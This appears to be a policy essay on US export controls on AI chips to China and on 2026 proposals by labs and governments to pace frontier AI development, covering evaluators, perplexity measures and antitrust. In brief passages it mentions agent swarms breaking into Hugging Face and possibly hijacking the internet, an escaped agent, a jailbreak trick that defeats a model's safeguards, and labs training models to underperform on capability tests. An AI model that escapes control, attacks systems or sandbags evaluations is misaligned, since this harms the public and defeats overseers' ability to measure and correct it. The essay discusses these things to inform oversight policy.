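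Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had far less computing power but plenty of fast memory, so it was better for running models than for training them. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped its sale as well, because China might use it in supercomputers. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Trump, and in July the administration reversed the decision. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology, and he linked the reversal to a deal on Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from the sales.

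The H20 was no less useful to the Chinese military in July than it had been in April, so a new view of the danger can't explain the reversal. The reversal also achieved little, as Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October.

### Selling a better chip

In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which has more than six times the H20's computing power. The next month BIS began reviewing such sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, including a 25% tariff and a limit on shipments to China of half the number of chips Nvidia shipped to American customers for domestic use. Jeffrey Kessler, who ran BIS, said the sales would "strengthen the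 American technology ecosystem".

Huang had lobbied for this decision for months. He argued that a ban would hand the Chinese market to Chinese chipmakers, who could then spend their profits on catching up. In May 2025 he had called the controls a failure and said Nvidia's share of that market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. Developers who write software for Nvidia's chips also find it hard to switch, so sales could keep them dependent on an American supplier.

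The government approved the sale of more than 400,000 H200 chips to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got approved to buy Nvidia chips*. It also approved New Matrix as a buyer. The *New York Times* found no sign of activity at New Matrix's address, and the company's owners had ties to an investment firm under American restrictions. The security review was therefore less strict than its supporters claimed.

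But few of the chips arrived. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Beijing was now holding up the trade by requiring its own import licences. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the quarter to 25 October. By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, and Nvidia then stopped shipping them without explaining why.

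Beijing's conduct partly supports Huang. It evidently restricted chip imports because it agreed with him that they would take business from Chinese chipmakers. But his plan to keep China dependent could only work if Beijing let Chinese companies buy the chips. The restrictions might also suggest that China's leaders care more about self-sufficiency than about building the most capable AI as soon as possible, but the evidence is weak because they let companies use American chips abroad.

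### The rule on rented chips

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips rented time on them in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. Since 2023, BIS had banned exports "for an entity" based in China, but it had not clearly said that the ban covered renting, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close this gap, but the Senate had not passed it by May.

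BIS closed this gap by regulation on 16 November. Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if it gives a Chinese company more computing power than about 750 H200s provide (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026)). They also need one for most shipments of advanced chips to Brazil and the four Southeast Asian countries. BIS maintains that renting such chips to Chinese companies had been illegal since 2023, which will surprise companies that were advised it was legal.

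Renting seems to have mattered more to Nvidia than licensed sales did. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) cites a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the rule might cut Nvidia's revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. Licensed sales were most recently running at less than $10 billion a year. But Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the rule would not reduce total revenue, because other customers were already waiting for chips. If she is right, lost sales are a poor argument against controls while chips are scarce, though this does not affect Huang's point about Chinese competitors.

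The Commerce Department published the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it and directed its release, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The week before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department under Lutnick was slow to restrict some of Nvidia's exports. Nvidia had also just lost its best advocate with Trump, because Huang had resigned after allegations that he had been involved with a suspected Chinese spy.

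Even so, Trump reportedly postponed tougher limits because he was about to visit China, telling journalists, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there" (Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*). He also suggested that Nvidia could sell China its newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once it had a better chip. As of late November, the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

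### Anthropic's case for a larger lead

Anthropic had called for tighter controls in May. Its paper *2028* (2026) argues that chips are what Chinese labs lack most, since they already have talented researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data. A lab with more chips can run more experiments, find better methods and use its own models to speed up research, so its lead grows. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

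Anthropic thinks Chinese labs stay close to American ones by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and using distillation, in which a lab trains its model on the outputs of a better one. It says Chinese labs have opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy American models this way. Anthropic thinks that if the United States and its allies stopped all this, they might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. That lead would give them time to set international rules and more influence over Beijing, and American labs would feel less pressure to skip safety tests.

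There is good evidence that chips are scarce in China, including complaints from executives at its leading labs. The figure of 12 to 24 months is less certain, because it comes from a scenario and depends on how much of the Chinese labs' progress is due to smuggling, renting and distillation. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because it competes with the labs it accuses of copying and needs many scarce chips itself.

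It also isn't clear that American labs would use a larger lead to be more careful. Amodei has argued that they can slow down by as much as they lead China, so a longer lead would permit a longer pause. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a bigger lead chooses more safety. But that leader is a single team, whereas the leading American labs are only a few months apart, so a lab that is two years ahead of its Chinese rivals can still lose its customers to another American lab.

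### Why a lead might make the race worse

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that a state seeking a decisive lead could fall behind anyway, provoke a war or lose control of the AI it builds. On war, they argue that states cannot count AI capability as they count missiles, so each side may misjudge the balance of power. If one side seems close to AI that could find submarines or stop missiles, the other may doubt that its nuclear weapons will still deter an attack, and in a crisis it might strike early. The political scientist James Fearon thinks a state could protect its weapons with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome, but Rendall and colleagues reply that an unfounded fear could still make a government act.

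In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) argues that the United States may want an overwhelming lead as a margin of safety, but Chinese leaders could see it as "a closing window" and act against Taiwan or American labs while they still could. He also asks what the lead is supposed to be in. One country can have the best model while another has more factories, robots and engineers, and a better test score does not give a country the capacity to build drones.

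Anthropic, by contrast, thinks China will cooperate more readily on safety when it is well behind. The record so far doesn't settle the matter. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, less than two years after the first chip controls, and again in September 2026, so the controls did not make talks impossible. China was also investing heavily in its chip industry before 2022, so it is hard to blame the controls for that effort. But nobody has seen how Beijing would respond to a two-year American lead, because the gap has never been that wide for long.

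### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one index. In January 2026 it used the index to compare when American and Chinese models reached the same level. The figures from Anthropic and Amodei are looser judgements.

| Date | What the estimate compares | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Epoch's index of test results since 2023 | China 7 months behind on average, and between 4 and 14 months at different times |
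| May 2026 | Anthropic's summary of estimates of model capability | China at least several months behind |
| November 2026 | Amodei's judgement of the leading labs | American labs seldom more than 6 to 12 months ahead |
| November 2026 | Bessent's judgement of chip technology | China "probably many years behind" |

China is therefore close behind in models but not in chips. Officials who say the United States can't risk a pause are usually thinking of models. The shortage of chips weakens their argument, because a Chinese lab that caught up during a pause would have trouble serving as many users or running as many experiments as American labs. Distillation weakens it further. If Chinese labs depend on copying American models as heavily as Anthropic believes, they would also slow down when American labs stopped releasing anything new to copy. A six-month pause might then shorten the American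 lead by much less than six months. This would not hold for a long pause, since Chinese researchers can make progress on their own.

### Safety in China

Amodei fears that Chinese labs would take risks that careful American labs avoid. According to Anthropic, only 3 of the 13 leading Chinese labs published any safety test results in 2025, and none published tests of whether its models could help make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. A US government centre found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These findings come from a competitor and a rival government, but it is easy to check whether the labs published test results.

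Open weights add to the problem, because anyone can remove the safeguards. An outside assessment in April found that Kimi K2.5, an open-weights model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, refused dangerous requests about weapons far less often than leading American models. Moonshot later published the weights of Kimi K3 as well, although Anthropic had thought Chinese labs were starting to keep their best models private.

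China regulates its labs more strictly than this record suggests, but mainly to screen for political content and other banned material. Since August 2023, a company has had to pass a security assessment and register its model before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. An official safety framework from September 2025 discusses the danger that people could lose control of AI, but labs don't have to follow it.

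### Are both countries racing to the same goal?

American officials describe AI development as a race with a winner. Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Chinese leaders also want their country to lead the world in AI, and a 2017 government plan set 2030 as the target date. But their main policy, AI Plus, promotes the use of AI throughout the economy, with a target of 70% adoption in key areas by 2027. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

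Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. Liang has said that DeepSeek's aim is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in 2025 that his company's ultimate goal was superintelligence. China's leaders could adopt such a goal later, particularly if they thought the United States was about to reach it. Their present policy is a reason to doubt that China would immediately overtake the United States if the United States slowed down, but it does not guarantee that China would hold back.

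The two governments use different names for the technology. After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the White House said they had agreed to call it "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Xinhua, China's official news agency, kept to "artificial intelligence" in *Urgent* (2026).

### How the governments answered the calls to slow down

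When American lab leaders called for slower AI development in September, the Trump administration refused. Bessent had already ruled out a pause because of China, and two days after Amodei's essay Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was a smart president. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

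In early December several senior Chinese advisers also rejected the idea of slowing down. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reported that Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that development mattered above all. He wanted restrictions only on systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who runs a state-backed institute on AI strategy, proposed safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in aviation. The advisers don't speak for the government, but their position was close to Washington's on speed and stricter on safety rules.

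In September Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, led the first dialogue on AI within the US-China trade negotiations. At the summit later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. A Chinese commentator with links to state television wrote that China wanted the next round to define a "major risk" and settle which incidents each side must report, and how quickly (Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*). Without such definitions, either government could decide that it did not need to report an escaped agent.

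United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) gave 27 November as the date of that round. Neither government appears to have announced a result, so it is unclear whether the round took place. Trump and Xi had met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but neither side put this in writing. Biden and Xi had made a narrower public commitment about nuclear weapons in 2024. None of these agreements covers how fast labs may advance.

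### An argument used selectively

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. Three days later he signed the executive order against state AI laws, which cited the race with China as a justification. The chip sales were much more likely to narrow the American lead than a disclosure law like California's SB 53. Washington approved over 500 times as many H200s for just three Chinese companies as a data centre can now rent to a Chinese company without a licence.

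Commercial interest explains the administration's support for chip sales and opposition to regulation better than its own defence does, because American companies wanted both policies. The administration can argue consistently that selling older chips and opposing regulation both help America win, if winning means that the world runs on American technology. But Beijing's import limits had undermined that defence by the summer of 2026, and Trump was still talking in November about selling Blackwells. China's control of rare earths also gave Trump a reason not to tighten the rules. In that respect, he was under real pressure from China as a supplier that could retaliate rather than as a competitor in AI.

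American officials facing the same rival reached different conclusions. Bessent cited the race with China both to reject a pause and to restrict chips, while Lutnick's department approved sales to buyers with doubtful connections. Policy tightened once Bessent's side wrote the rule and Huang was gone, although China had not become more dangerous that month. Officials had a good deal of freedom over chips despite the race, and they used less of it when the companies asked for help in slowing down.

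## The attempt of 2026 to slow down together

Lab leaders wanted Washington to help them slow down without losing ground to one another. In June 2026 Anthropic said the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. OpenAI had said the day before that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules. Over the next six months, lab employees and then their chief executives proposed ways to make caution less of a disadvantage for any one company.

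### The employees' letter

In July employees of frontier labs published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. More than 1,000 people signed in about the first week, and the total later passed 1,300. Their signatures did not commit their employers to anything.

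The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, identified three claims behind the request: that labs are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be seriously dangerous, and that an ability to pace would help. The employees gave no specific evidence for any of them. The institute thought the first had real support. In one experiment on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved the result by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in about the same time. But it was unclear whether automation was already speeding up AI progress as a whole. Anthropic's tests suggested that it was, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August.

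The institute also called "pacing" vague, since it could describe many different policies. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which appeared about a week after the letter, set out four:

- A temporary pause, during which labs would use all their computing power to serve customers.
- A rule that labs spend at least 70% of their computing power on customers, for instance, and 25% on safety research that they publish.
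- A rule that labs may use a model in AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.
- A limit on the risk each lab may create, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, as estimated by outside assessors.

The project would use the pause as a stopgap. It considers the limit on risk the best rule if governments can administer it competently, but admits that a risk of 1% a month is enormous by aviation standards.

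### What changed Amodei's mind

On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, explained why he had seen little sense in the slowdown that campaigners called for in 2023. He thought labs would have had nothing useful to do with the time. The models of 2023 could not pursue long tasks coherently or deceive people much, so he compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In his view, the models of 2026 misbehaved in ways that researchers could learn from.

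This is a reasonable account of what alignment researchers could have done in 2023, but governments could also have used the time to train inspectors and develop ways to check a slowdown. Three years later, the July signatories were still asking for such methods.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Second, he cited the break-in at Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He believed an extra year or two before models became that capable could greatly reduce the risk. The break-in is the stronger reason, because Epoch AI's results did not show the acceleration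 he described.

He proposed three steps, which did not have to come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

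Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step whatever its competitors did, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI the same day. On 21 September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for international standards, common measurements and shared procedures for reporting incidents.

### Two plans on one day

On 30 November both companies published more detailed plans. Amodei outlined five principles for an American law. The conservative site Hot Air opposes them but summarised them at length in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026):

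- Labs would have to assess a frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before release, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
- Every frontier lab would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- After training a significantly more capable model, a lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. An agency could lengthen the wait.
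- An agency would set capability thresholds and block models that crossed them without the required safeguards, even if the danger was not imminent.

In June Amodei suggested regulating AI models much like the FAA regulates aircraft. His November plan gives more of the checking to people outside the company than the FAA did with the 737 MAX. He also opposed broad preemption of state laws and wanted labs to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed the new law, as thezvi noted with approval.

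Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* a few hours after Amodei's essay. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, may surpass people. They argued that even an AI that shared human values might be hard to control if people could no longer understand it. The limits would rise as safeguards and human abilities improved, and a lab would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before crossing each one. Anews reported that the first limit would depend on whether people could still reliably monitor what a model did.

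They suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is ten.

| | Amodei's plan | Altman and Brockman's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits | Congress and a federal agency | The labs, by agreement |
| When a lab must hold back | After training a much stronger model, or at a threshold without the required safeguards | At a threshold without sufficient safeguards |
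| Who checks | Government testers and embedded evaluators | Not specified |
| What happens to a lab that goes ahead anyway | The government can block the model | Not specified |

Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI also did not say where the first limit should be. The article reports OpenAI's argument that without shared standards, a lab that slows down cannot know whether others are doing the same. Knowing this might be enough if each lab would rather slow down when the others do (an assurance game). If each would rather keep going whatever the others do (a prisoner's dilemma), OpenAI's plan would fail without a penalty. Amodei's plan could work in either case, but it needs an act of Congress. The two plans could be combined, and Amodei welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure.

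### Agreements between competitors

Labs that agree among themselves to slow down may break competition law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually condemn an agreement between competitors to limit output, whatever its purpose, and a promise by several labs to train fewer models could look like such an agreement. Safety may not be a valid defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe work. The Court left it to Congress to decide whether competition in a trade does harm.

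Judges have reason to be suspicious of such agreements. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, which spared them from competing to make cleaner cars. Labs could likewise use an agreement on pacing to save money or keep out newcomers.

Amodei conceded in September that some of the most useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) offers labs advice on reducing the legal risk. Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan, and they can lobby together for a law that binds them all. The Sherman Act restricts agreements, not independent decisions, so even a lab with a good legal reason not to sign a pact can still slow down alone.

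### Measuring a slower pace

An agreement on speed also needs a measure that competitors trust. OpenAI has released perplexity figures for its models over time. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, suggested this measure on 22 November. He admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's figures also come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

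A lab could cheat on ordinary capability tests by training a model to do badly on them. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually catch this by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks and by having AI systems search the lab's research for signs of cheating.

Auditors could instead check how labs use their computing power. It is again hard to tell safety research from capability research, especially as a lab knows far more about its own experiments than a regulator does. The project would therefore make labs publish the results and nearly all the code from the share of computing power they devote to safety. A lab that secretly used this share to improve its models would pay for all the research, and its competitors would get the benefits. But a lab might then keep its best methods out of its safety experiments to avoid publishing them, which would make the experiments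 less useful. A lab could also have an outside firm produce training data and then buy it, so the project would ban labs from buying data made by AI.

Much of what this work requires does not exist yet. The Institute for Progress recommends an annual budget of at least $84 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing body that Amodei wants to set the thresholds. It also recommends a data centre whose use outsiders could fully verify. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's June proposal set out preemption in far more detail than measurements, thresholds or assessors.

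Pacing can also break down in Fudenberg and Koh's model if a lab learns too late that its competitor has resumed racing. OpenAI said nothing for three weeks after it restarted training in October, so a competitor that had paused in response to OpenAI's pause could have learned of the restart too late.

### What the evaluators could see

Embedded evaluators could shorten such delays if they were free to report what they saw. Amodei and Altman both promised in September to let evaluators publish their findings independently. But on 5 October their companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report based on two people who knew about the talks. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve full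 reports. The companies' worry about trade secrets was understandable, since an evaluator might later work for a competitor.

Anthropic's position had changed by 15 October, when it announced its arrangement with METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal tools. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three levels of evaluator, with only METR at the highest. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations a month later.

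| Lab and evaluator | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Close to an employee's, except for customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Anthropic cannot veto a report but can redact narrow categories |
| Anthropic: SecureBio | Limited reviews | Anthropic must approve the findings |
| OpenAI: METR | Narrower than METR had proposed | METR had earlier obtained the right to disclose redactions at Anthropic; terms at OpenAI are less clear |
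| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they can interview and can withhold information | Apollo can explain publicly what limited its work |
| OpenAI: Transluce | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | Unclear |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | "Deep access", which neither side has defined | Unclear |

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported most of these restrictions. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which praised the choice of evaluators, also concluded that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise of employee-like access. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had plausibly met the weaker terms of the White House accord. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the arrangement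 a pilot, so OpenAI may still expand it.

METR's experience at Anthropic shows that trade secrets can hinder even an evaluator with good access. METR freely stated its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic said it had redacted evidence that could speed up other developers. That may well be true, because evidence of how one lab became faster can show others how to do the same. METR was allowed to say that it had seen the redacted evidence, so readers can at least judge how much they are taking on trust.

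Another difficulty is evaluators' financial ties to the companies they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need to be independent of the company they assess. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays its other embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and that the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators has published an open letter against such commercial ties.

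Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors inside large banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors have power only because the state requires banks to admit them and can fine banks that misbehave. An evaluator earning a fraction of a lab engineer's salary may also hope for a job at the lab. Amodei's November plan answers the first objection by making evaluators compulsory, but a poorly paid government inspector could also be tempted by a lab job. In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), one of the evaluators warns that the work "may not amount to much" if labs give its findings little weight in their decisions.

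### The labs that kept going

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), from the partisan site Freedom Bunker. Google said the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents. In September Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Demis Hassabis had suggested he would support managing the pace of AI, but by then, according to the Institute for Progress, he no longer headed Google DeepMind.

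Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested in September that the industry did not need a general slowdown. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. OpenAI and Anthropic had also held back models. These delays support his view that a lab can hold back a model without a common rule, but they don't show that every lab would do so, or for long enough.

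These releases are weak evidence that Google took advantage of its competitors' caution. It probably trained most of the models before it could have responded to Amodei's September essay, and a lab can slow its research while still releasing finished work. No public figures clearly show customers leaving OpenAI or Anthropic because of the halts. Both companies kept selling their existing models and releasing new ones. A business with a yearly contract would take months to switch, and Anthropic's delay in pretraining, which began in November, could not affect its products until 2027. Any customers who did move to Google in those weeks might have done so because they preferred its new models or its prices.

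The proposed law did not cover labs in China. According to Hot Air, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November, scored 0.6 points below GPT-6 Astra on one index. Two days before Amodei's September essay, 33 researchers at ByteDance and several Chinese institutions had published a five-stage plan for AI that improves itself, ending with systems that rewrite their own methods of improvement. But the Chinese government also warns about recursive self-improvement in its safety framework, so the two governments share at least one of the fears behind pacing. A foreign ministry spokesman responded to the essay by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run *Global Times* called it a "Cold War playbook".

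### Who would gain from the rules

Critics accuse Amodei of seeking regulatory capture. Hot Air argues that the evaluators belong to the same small movement as Anthropic's founders, and that only the largest labs could easily afford the new duties. It also quotes a critic who says Anthropic's sample bill would cover any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, about 1% of what today's frontier models use. Amodei replies that the rules he supports apply "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". The sample bill's threshold, which the EU also uses, does not fit that description well, but Congress could raise the threshold or exempt companies with low revenue, as California did.

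Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but notes that his proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic. This is a reason to let somebody else write the details, but not necessarily to reject the principles. Several of the proposals would also restrict Anthropic, particularly the wait before a new model can help build the next one, since the company had told investors it would fall behind without recursive self-improvement.

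Another worry is that officials would misuse the power to block models. The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* argues that a president could use it against a company he dislikes. Anthropic knows this risk, because Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The institute wants a clear threshold and a hearing before a judge. It gives some credit to Anthropic's draft, which defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The AI Futures Project also thinks simple limits on computing power are harder to turn against a single company than a judgement about risk.

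Others dismiss the campaign as marketing around Anthropic's share listing. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software blogger says he has heard the same plea for regulation since 2019, and Karpf remarked that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public. The timing was convenient. But Amodei published his first essay two months before the listing, and the company warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures might slow it down, which could have discouraged them from buying shares. His motives do not affect whether a 60-day wait would work.

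### Too much or too little

Hot Air's main objection is that a law binding only American labs would hand the lead to China. If an American agency blocked a model's release, companies could also turn to similar Chinese open-weights models, which can cost as little as one-thirtieth as much. This is a serious problem for the power to block releases but a much smaller one for the 60-day wait, because a lab could sell its new model during that time and would only have to keep it out of its own research.

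Amodei would protect the American lead by tightening controls on chips. A short slowdown would also hold back Chinese labs that copy American models, and the AI Futures Project adds that those labs would have fewer new methods to steal.

Other critics think the plan would achieve too little. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compared Amodei's September proposal to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour. After seeing Anthropic's own 14-day wait, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that he should have said 85 instead of 50.

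In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much waiting after each new AI model would delay superintelligence. They estimated that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126, so each extra day of waiting gains about two days. If that ratio held, labs would have to wait about six months after each new AI model to gain even one year of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for. The estimate depends heavily on one forecasting model, but Lifland reached similar figures with a model from the same group.

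Amodei can reply that an agency could lengthen the wait, which is only one of his five principles. Blocking models at capability thresholds might delay them much longer, depending on where the agency set the thresholds. He gave no figure for that delay, so it is unknown whether the full plan would gain a year.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and ban superintelligence permanently. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic even for Amodei's milder plan. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects a law to have better prospects once Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. But Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and he could veto a bill based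 on the five principles as easily as a ban.
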